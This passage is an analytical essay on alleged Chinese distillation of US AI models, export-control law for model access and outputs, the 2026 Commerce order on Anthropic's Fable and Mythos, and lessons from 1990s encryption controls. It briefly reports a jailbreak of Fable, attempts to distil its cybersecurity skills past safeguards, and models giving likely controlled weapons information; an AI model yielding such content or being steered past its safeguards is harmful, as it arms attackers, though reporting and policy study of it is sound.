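The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the name of any OpenAI model. They probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

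Claude Sonnet 4 appeared six days before R1-0528, and GPT-5 two weeks before V3.1, which leaves very little time to collect answers and train on them. V3.2 would have allowed enough time for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, well after the agencies say the campaign ended ("mid-2025"). The simplest explanation is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models and gave the wrong end date, though nobody outside can check this without their data.

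Even if the claim holds for later versions, that doesn't support it for the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Of the listed teachers, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o certainly existed in time to train it, and neither writes a long reasoning trace before answering. OpenAI's o1 does, but it isn't on the list. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that figure is for the first V3, and most of the listed teachers came too late to influence that model.

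Benchmark scores also don't show the pattern one would expect if these campaigns had been the main reason Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, uses an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap between the best American and Chinese models was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. Most of the narrowing had therefore happened by the time R1 appeared, only months after the agencies' earliest date for the campaigns, and the gap widened during 2025, when several of them were under way. SCSP itself cautions that convergence does not establish causation. However, developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have widened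 further in 2025 if they had stopped.

### Did Fable teach Kimi K3?

The accusation about Kimi K3 is easier to examine because it involves one teacher and one student. Kratsios and the three agencies said Moonshot had used Fable, and the agencies specified "significant" data from Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in early June 2026, and the government directive described earlier then made it unavailable for 18 days. K3 was already out when Kratsios spoke on 22 July. Moonshot would have had less than four weeks to collect answers and would also have needed time to train on them. Lambert thinks Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3, though it could help later models.

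Anthropic's reports offer the government little support on this point. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that only one of the misuse cases it describes, a distillation case, involved Fable or the more advanced Mythos models. The company describes Zhipu trying to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills and giving up because of the safeguards. In Moonshot's case, it says the vast majority of a sample of almost 300,000 forwarded requests went to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The government may have other sources, and Moonshot could have bought Fable answers from resellers that Anthropic did not trace. But on the public evidence, Opus probably contributed more to K3 than Fable did.

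### Replies from Beijing and the companies

The Chinese government has defended distillation without denying that companies use it. Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department at a meeting in Chengdu in July that distillation was a standard method of AI development, and that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found none that told companies to distil American models.

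The same official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an obvious interest in their answer.

The companies have mostly said nothing. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop in July and did not immediately respond to Reuters in November. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about its researchers' paper. In material accompanying the *Nature* version of its R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek had already acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but it said that it had not deliberately added such text in the final stage of pretraining.

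### Slower releases in November

By late 2026, American providers had made their models harder to distil, and the effect on Chinese developers was a rough test of how much they relied on those models. People familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai told Reuters on 26 November that the change had affected both companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. One person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too.

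A second restriction took effect at almost the same time. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to provide Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power from advanced American chips. The effects of the two restrictions are easy to confuse, but the timelines in the sources partly separate them.

| | Linked to safeguards against distillation | Linked to limits on computing power |
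|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its November date, partly for this reason; the company still hoped to release it by the end of the year | Could push the release to early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Slower work, with no length given | The gap between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing |

By these accounts, the safeguards had already delayed Z.ai by perhaps a few weeks. The chip rule could delay both companies much longer, but that is a forecast. The Moonshot forecast is also a worst case, because it assumes the company loses all the foreign capacity it rents to train its models. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips.

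The two restrictions also interact. Lambert describes distillation as a way to get more computing power, because the provider's chips generate the data. A company that loses access to Claude has to generate more training data itself when it also has fewer chips. Some of the delay that the sources attribute to a shortage of chips may therefore be a later effect of losing the distilled data.

Moonshot was still distilling. According to Constantin, it had switched to Google's and Meta's latest models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. The slowdown in November therefore reflects the effect of switching to other American models, and losing access to all of them would presumably cause a larger slowdown.

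## Is an answer from an API an export of technology?

Even if answers from American models help Chinese developers, export law can restrict them only where a provider exports something. Under the current Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a few individual answers probably are exports of controlled technology. The ordinary answers that distillers collect by the million probably are not, and letting a foreigner use a model probably isn't either. The Commerce Department took a much broader view in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before a court had ruled on whether it had the power to issue it.

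### What counts as controlled information

Technology in the EAR always relates to an item, and the Commerce Control List generally covers only the technology "required" for the items on it. BIS defines this as the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In its example, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or above. A manufacturer using technologies A, B and C can reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E brings the product to 400 or above. Only D and E are "required", although the manufacturer uses all five.

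Much of what a turbine maker could learn from a model resembles A, B and C. An explanation of how nickel alloys behave at high temperatures would help with any blade, including blades that need no licence. A cooling design that lets a blade withstand temperatures above a limit on the list would be closer to D.

The EAR do not cover published information, which BIS defines as information the public can get without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open website or a subscription that anyone can buy. Models learn largely from public text, so many of their answers probably count as published. But Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. It also argues that a reply written for one customer is not published just because anyone can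 use the model.

A provider might argue that its API's answers are published because anyone can subscribe. That is hard to argue for Claude, because Anthropic does not offer it commercially in China and limits what users may do with the answers. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that copyright does not count as a restriction on passing information on, so a contract term may not count either. Still, the limits that make distillation unauthorized also make it harder to call the answers published.

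### Beijing, Ohio and a distiller

Suppose a customer in Beijing asks an American model how to write a spreadsheet formula. The provider exports the answer when its server sends the text out of the United States, but it needs no licence because the formula isn't required for anything on the control list. Now suppose the customer asks how to coat turbine blades so that they survive temperatures above a controlled limit, and the model produces a working method that nobody has published. By sending that answer, the provider has probably exported controlled technology to China.

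Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, applies the same reasoning to hacking. If the EAR control certain equipment and software for cyberattacks, an answer needed to develop or use them is arguably technology too. Just Security describes tests by the Law Reform Institute suggesting that models can already produce this kind of information about weapons. The institute asked models from four American developers plain questions, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably fall under the State Department's separate controls on military technology. The testers built nothing from the answers, so they could not confirm that the instructions worked. Whether they work may also matter legally, because wrong instructions are unlikely to count as necessary for making anything.

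If a Chinese student in Ohio asked the same question about coatings, the written reply would be a release to a foreign person. That would make it a deemed export to China, even though nothing left the country. Yet a professor could teach the student the same method in a listed university course without a licence, because the EAR exclude information released through such courses.

The third customer is a distiller in Beijing that collects ten million answers about programming, mathematics and software tools and trains a model on them. No single answer is controlled. The government could argue that together the answers are information necessary to develop an item, the student model. But BIS would first have to control that model, and its only entry for AI models covers a limited set of weights. The answers would also have to be "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for the student's performance,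 and no single answer is, because the student would perform just as well without it.

BIS could try to treat the whole series of replies as one export, since someone who mails a blueprint abroad in strips has still exported the blueprint. But the blueprint existed before it was cut up, and the recipient only has to put it back together, whereas the distiller's answers don't add up to any document that the provider had.

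Republication creates another gap, because publishing information normally takes it outside the EAR. The s1 team published reasoning traces from Google's model, and a developer in Beijing can download them without contacting Google. In 2016, a commenter pointed out that the definition of "published" did not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and left such cases to other laws.

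### Who exports the answer?

Just Security argues that the provider should apply for a licence for the few answers that need one. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control what goes abroad, and the provider decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so a provider could be liable even when a customer obtained the answer by trickery.

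An older advisory opinion supports the opposite conclusion. BIS (2009) told a company selling computing capacity that it was not the exporter of data its customers produced with that capacity, and that it did not have to ask about their nationality. But those customers ran programs on their own data, and the company could not see what they were running. A model provider's own system generates the answer, so the provider is more like an engineer replying to a letter than a firm renting out computers.

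Under a provision that BIS added in 2016, anyone who causes a release of technology to themselves, by using a password or otherwise, needs the same authorisation as an exporter would. BIS explained that a hacker who breaks into a database is responsible for the release, and the unwitting owner is not. A distiller using fraudulent accounts might likewise be responsible, though the provider would be liable if it knew what was happening. The provision would apply only if the model's answers were controlled technology.

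A provider that accepted responsibility would struggle to act on it. Deciding whether technical information is controlled can take an expert hours, according to Just Security, but a model provider has to decide within seconds. The result also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which a customer can misstate. Refusing every question that might involve a controlled subject would make the model much less useful to engineers and researchers.

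### The weights stay on the server

Weights fit the definition of technology far better than answers do, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". But an API customer never receives the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the provider's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needs to fix safety problems.

BIS tried to limit that effect in entry 4E091, its control on model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and required a licence for every destination. It exempted releases to permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries. It also exempted closed models trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best open one,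 so fewer closed models would need a licence as open models improved.

A distilled model could easily escape this control. If its developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, the entry does not apply. A closed model built on an open one falls under it only if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever is higher. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Consider a student with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and the 70 billion tokens estimated earlier for the largest campaign in Anthropic's February account:

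6 × 2.8 trillion × 70 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

One pass over the data would use about a twentieth of the minimum computation specified in the entry. Reinforcement learning could add much more, but distillation reduces the amount of computation needed.

The regulations that BIS had online in April 2026 still referred to 4E091, so the control remained in the EAR at that date, though it was unenforced. Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule containing the entry, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded.

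### Does access release the model?

Since API customers never receive the weights, and most answers need no licence, a government that wants to restrict all foreign use has to treat access itself as an export. For years BIS did not treat access to cloud computing as an export. Its 2009 opinion described computing capacity as a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. In 2011, BIS added that cloud companies did not need deemed-export licences for the foreign administrators who maintain their systems (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). It did not decide what would happen if a cloud company released controlled technology to other foreigners.

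BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the opinion closest to the case of a model API. It addresses whether customers abroad receive an export when they use an application on an American server without downloading it. BIS said they do not receive an export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

The EAR control some services. An American company needs a licence if it knows that its work will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, even if it exports nothing. BIS applied this rule to cloud providers in 2009, and the rule would presumably cover model providers too. It is weak against distillation because it requires knowledge, and a provider that doesn't know who is behind an account will rarely know what the customer is building. Also, most of the campaigns Anthropic described sought commercially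 useful skills rather than help with weapons.

A Harvard Law Review essay makes two main objections to treating access as a release. First, BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A person who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Second, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, or compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. The essay argues that access to a model should likewise not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

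The essay predicted that Commerce would reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The regulations give that reply some support. A release can occur through "visual or other inspection", and BIS wrote in 2016 that this could include inspection by hearing or touch. Putting millions of planned questions to a model might also qualify, and Anthropic has described campaigns that did this. The object-code exclusion is an express exception, and BIS has never written one for models. It also applies only to deemed exports, so it helps a foreign student in Ohio more than a distiller in Beijing. The EAR also include a warning not to treat advisory opinions as determinations of what the regulations cover, which weakens the cloud letters as a defence.

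This argument is reasonable for distillers but weak for other users. A translator in Toronto who sends forty prompts a week has not inspected the model in a way that reveals how to build another. Even for distillers, the argument depends on what the controlled technology is. If it is the weights, a successful distiller still doesn't learn them, because it trains different weights that produce similar behaviour. If it is the model's ability, the government has to explain how an ability counts as information and which item it is necessary for.

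### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks. On 12 June, the company received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

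The order covered foreigners both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whose use the order did not restrict.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm considers the models' reported hacking abilities a factual basis for that concern, but it found no precedent for using a rule about certain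 countries to restrict every foreigner.

Commerce had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's list of forms that technology can take includes "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, when it could not have meant systems like Fable. Lutnick did not identify any item that someone would need Fable or Mythos to make. He could have argued, as Rozenshtein suggests, that particular answers were technology for cyberattack tools, but he restricted the models entirely, even for translation and spreadsheets.

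The letter was also unusually broad for an "is informed" letter. BIS normally uses these letters to restrict dealings with particular customers, such as Chinese chip companies that may be involved in weapons work, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration had exempted most of its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

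On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, questioned the legal basis. They asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the military-intelligence finding (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies and, if not, on what authority it had skipped that process.

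### Was the order about distillation?

Lutnick gave no detailed reasons in the letter. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relays a Reuters report that Lutnick pointed to possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Most accounts say the decision was set off by a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A researcher at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly found one in Fable, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly alerted the administration.

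Former White House lead AI adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and said other public models could do the same things. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and was fighting the company in court.

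The link to distillation rests on a single-source claim, described in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), that officials acted partly because a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil or reverse-engineer it. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company.

The order's scope also makes distillation an unlikely main motive. It covered two new models and left Anthropic's older ones available. Most of the Moonshot requests that Anthropic later sampled had gone to Opus, which the order did not cover. Officials may have wanted to protect the newest models first, but an order meant to stop existing distillation campaigns would presumably have covered the models that distillers were using.

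Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive ability, even if rivals have that ability too. Anthropic relied on the first reason in its defence, saying that other models could do what Fable did. The second is easier to administer and lets officials act before a capability spreads, but nearly every advanced model has some ability that they could call sensitive. Governments would face the same choice in controlling distillation. If a Chinese developer can get similar training data from another provider's model, restricting one American model achieves little.

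### Easing, withdrawal and a lawsuit

Commerce eased the order on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases for the models (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at the government's request. There was no public sign of a similar letter in that case.

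On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls on both models after BIS evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned on 1 July. Lutnick's statement did not settle whether access had been an export or whether Commerce could impose the same requirement again.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the original letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. He attributed the decision to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026), which could refer to distillation or to hackers using the model directly. He said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary process for pre-release government testing.

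Meanwhile, Legion Legaltech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, asking it to cancel the order and block its enforcement. The company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act and that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which sanctions law protects. The case was pending when Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. A judge could well decide that the withdrawal leaves nothing to rule on, and the theory that access is an export would then remain untested in court.

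### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered settling the question by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already claims, and only one chamber had voted on the bill.

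The Act would remove the hardest part of the government's argument, because BIS could require a licence for access without showing that a customer had seen any technology or that any answer was controlled. BIS would still have to establish that the model was an item subject to the EAR. For the largest closed models, it could do that by enforcing 4E091. Mayer Brown suggests another way, which is to publish technical thresholds in a temporary category that BIS keeps for items it has not yet classified. All developers would then know in advance which models the government wanted to restrict, which Anthropic did not know when it released Fable.

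Such a rule could also be much narrower than the June order. It could require licences only for customers in China or for named companies, which would not affect the translator in Toronto. But a distiller that opens thousands of accounts under false names does not look like a customer in China, so the licence requirement would have no effect unless the provider identified it.

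## What does the history of cryptography export control show?

The United States has tried before to license something people can copy at almost no cost. Until January 2000, it restricted exports of strong encryption, the software and hardware that scramble a message so only someone with the right key can read it. The restrictions probably slowed the use of encryption abroad, but they also weakened products that Americans used. The government dropped most of them before the courts settled whether they were constitutional. Distillation should be easier to control in one respect, because a distiller needs a provider to keep answering queries, while a foreign user of encryption needed only one copy of a program.

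### Forty bits

For decades the State Department regulated encryption as a munition. Its munitions list, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), included tanks, body armour and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy". Before 1983, every export needed its own licence.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, describes two purposes behind the export controls. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, because American intelligence agencies read foreign communications, and to monitor and influence what companies built. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to intercept messages would eventually decline.

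In 1992, the government agreed with software publishers that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce Department's lighter rules if they used one of two named ciphers with a 40-bit key. Such programs often exchanged that key through a public-key system, which the rules limited to 512 bits. To test a product, the State Department sent the vendor a key and test data to encrypt. The product qualified if the vendor's result matched the known answer.

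A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) attacked one with an $83,000 graphics computer that tried about 830,000 keys a second:

2⁴⁰ ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

That is the time needed to try every key, and the student found the right one in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machine would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the American standard cipher of the time. The Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. But the limit was easy to apply, since anyone could check the length of a key.

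### The same code on disk and on paper

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypted e-mail with keys far longer than the export limit. Copies soon reached the internet and other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

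The engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code of several ciphers, needed an export licence. Officials replied in March 1994 that it did not. Karn then submitted a diskette containing the same code, and they classified the diskette as a munition. Karn conceded that typing or scanning the code from the book would take more time and effort than using the diskette, and the government used this concession as part of its defence in court.

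PGP's supporters took advantage of the distinction. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and corrected the scanning errors. They then compiled a working program without anyone having to send a controlled file out of the United States.

President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department in an executive order of 15 November 1996, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997). Commerce treated encryption more strictly than other software. It normally exempted software that was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already available from foreign sources, but it did not exempt encryption software on these grounds. For encryption alone, it also widened the meaning of "export" to include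 posting a program on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions. Printed code stayed exempt, though the department reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan.

The Commerce Department set a precedent in 1996 by giving encryption software its own definition of an export, which it had not done for access to AI models before the June 2026 order. But it made the 1996 change in a published rule, not a letter to one company, and the new definition still concerned people obtaining a copy of a program.

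### Three lawsuits about source code

Karn sued and lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code on the diskette, but he upheld the control because the government was regulating what the code could do and not the ideas in it. Karn also argued that the restriction protected nothing, since the same ciphers were already available abroad. Richey refused to consider this argument, calling it a disagreement with the president's foreign policy judgment.

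Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, which turned a one-way hash function into an encryption system. A hash function condenses data into a short value, and if the function is one-way, nobody can work back from the value to the data. The munitions list covered encryption but not these functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that this was absurd because anyone could use them to build encryption. State Department officials told him he needed a licence to publish his code.

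The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint on speech, which American courts rarely allow. The rules let officials refuse a licence on broad national security or foreign policy grounds, set no firm deadline once an application went to the president, and barred applicants from challenging the final decision in court.

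The ruling was narrow. The majority said that much software is not expressive, and left open whether compiled object code counts as expression at all. They objected above all to the licensing procedure, so a scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and court review might have survived. The dissenting judge thought the majority had misunderstood encryption code. He wrote that most people who obtain it want to protect their messages and have no interest in reading the code.

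Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he submitted were subject to export controls. He also worried that he might not be able to accept foreign students in the class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way".

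### The retreat of January 2000

By the time the Sixth Circuit ruled, Commerce had removed most of the restrictions. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, created broad licence exceptions. Companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad after a technical review, and they could usually start shipping 30 days after filing a complete request. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for retail products. Anyone could publish open-source encryption code without a review if they e-mailed the bureau a copy or the web address. Restrictions on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place.

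The new rules also helped to end the lawsuits. An appeals court had sent Karn's case back for reconsideration after the move to Commerce, without reversing the 1996 decision. Once the rules changed, Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot, writing in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". The Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion in Bernstein's case so that a larger panel could rehear it, but the rules changed before the rehearing. Bernstein (2003) reported in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* that a government lawyer assured the trial judge that officials would not enforce several parts of the remaining rules, and the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether those rules were constitutional. Junger's case went back to the trial court to be reconsidered under the new rules.

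*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post by a writer on cryptography law, describes a government strategy of easing the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down, and promising not to prosecute people whom the remaining wording still covered. This left *Junger* as the leading precedent. Hoefer writes that the debates after these lawsuits settled that governments can control intangible code. That fairly describes later practice, but the courts never finally decided the question.

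The Bureau of Export Administration relaxed the controls again later in 2000, ending the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, but part of the regime survived. A decade later the bureau, by then renamed BIS, was still revising the review and reporting requirements in *Encryption Export Controls*. The government had largely given up on delaying the spread of encryption, but it kept a way to see what companies were selling, the other purpose the National Research Council had described.

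### Did the controls work?

Critics of the controls relied on a running survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company. By March 1996 the company had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide, and it judged the foreign ones to be about as good as the American ones. The count overstates what a foreign buyer could use. The company had obtained physical copies of fewer than 10% of the products it had brochures for. When the Council's committee read some of the foreign brochures, it found serious weaknesses in the products, such as a British one that accepted a single-character key. However, the committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

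Most people use whatever encryption is built into their browser or word processor, and in the 1990s American companies made most of that software. A government study published in January 1996 found no foreign-made general-purpose software that included encryption. The National Research Council therefore concluded that export controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide.

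Supporters can make a reasonable case from this finding. The controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, which did not become freely exportable until 2000. In the meantime, a significant share of the foreign traffic that agencies intercepted was unencrypted. Even a few years of readable messages might have justified the commercial losses, though only people with access to the intelligence could judge whether they did.

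This defence has two problems. Encryption was uncommon in the United States too, where no law restricted its use, so part of the delay abroad probably came from lack of interest. The major powers also already had practically unbreakable encryption of their own. The controls therefore had the most effect on ordinary companies and people, and on adversaries without the skill to build their own encryption.

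Export controls weakened security for Americans too. Netscape sold a boxed browser in North America with keys of up to 128 bits, but limited the free download to 40 bits because foreigners could obtain it. Most of its American users had the weaker version because the download was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often would not. One multinational told the Council that intruders had copied computer files at an office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install there because the site was Chinese-owned.

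Tech Monitor reported that the Council recommended making products with 56-bit encryption easy to export and raising the threshold as technology improved. A fixed limit becomes less useful each year as computers get faster. Four years after the government agreed to the 40-bit limit, a student could already break 40-bit encryption.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The weak ciphers outlasted the export rules that led to them. When a browser and a secure website connect, they agree on a cipher that both support. Many servers still supported the export ciphers long after 2000 because nobody had removed them.

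In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit public key, and because of a bug, many browsers accepted it even though they had not requested one. The attacker could then factor the key for about $100 of rented computing and read or change the traffic.

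Logjam, disclosed two months later, exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself. It attacked Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers use to agree on a secret key over an open line. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number for their export-grade version. After about a week of calculations for that prime, an attacker could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

A weaker "export" version of a hosted AI model would create some of the same problems while it existed, because a provider might give it to everyone rather than check each customer's nationality. But it would be much easier to retire, because the provider could remove it from its own servers in a day. The export ciphers were installed on millions of machines that no single company controlled.

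### Encryption and distillation compared

| Feature | Encryption software in the 1990s | Distilling a hosted model | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient needs | One copy of a program | Continuing access to a service | Distillation |
| Underlying know-how | Published mathematics | Private weights, but published training methods | Distillation |
| Test for what needs a licence | Key length | None that works on a single answer | Encryption |
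| Foreign alternatives | Many products, few in popular software | Chinese models, usually somewhat weaker | Unclear |
| Free speech | Source code protected, though security can outweigh it | Unsettled | Unclear |
| Cost to American sellers | Lost exports | Small for a narrow rule, large for a broad one | Depends on the rule |
| After one leak | Unlimited copies | Little from one account, unlimited copies of a published student | Distillation, until publication |

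The biggest difference between encryption software and a model is that the model's provider can keep refusing service. In 1994, a State Department letter suggested two ways to post encryption software legally. The host could accept only connections from the United States and Canada, or it could keep the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes and display the current name beside a notice that only Americans and Canadians were allowed to use it. The second method would have stopped only foreigners who obeyed the notice, and anyone who got past either one would have had the program permanently. A model provider that closes a distiller's account after a month can't recover the answers it has already given, but it can withhold any more. The answers already given also lose value as better models appear.

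Secrecy gives the provider another advantage. Snuffle fits on fewer than four printed pages, and a competent programmer abroad could write a strong cipher from a textbook, but nobody can reproduce a frontier model's weights that way. However, the flawed products in the Council's review suggest that the hard part of encryption was often the engineering, and the leading Chinese AI companies are good at engineering. In this respect, they are more like the major powers that made their own ciphers than the ordinary buyers whom the controls delayed.

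What a distillation rule should prohibit is much harder to define than what an encryption rule should. An official in 1995 could inspect one product, find a 56-bit key and require a licence, because that product had the controlled ability on its own. The harm in distillation comes from the whole collection of a model's answers, so an official could not find the controlled ability in any single answer.

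Foreign alternatives matter more under today's law than they did to Judge Richey. The Export Control Reform Act requires officials considering a control on an emerging technology to take into account its development abroad, the control's effect on American development and how effective the control is likely to be. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would fail that test. A distiller that loses one American provider can turn to another, as Moonshot did. If every American provider refused, it could still use Chinese models as teachers, but they would probably be less useful in fields where American models are well ahead.

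The speech cases do not apply neatly to AI models. Weights are closer to object code than to source code, since people cannot read them, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code is protected. A model's answers are readable text, but it is unclear whose speech they are. A court that treated the answers as protected speech would probably ask the same questions as in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. An open-ended power to license access, with no deadline or court review, would be vulnerable to challenge. A ban on all foreign users would also be vulnerable if the government could not show that it materially reduced distillation.

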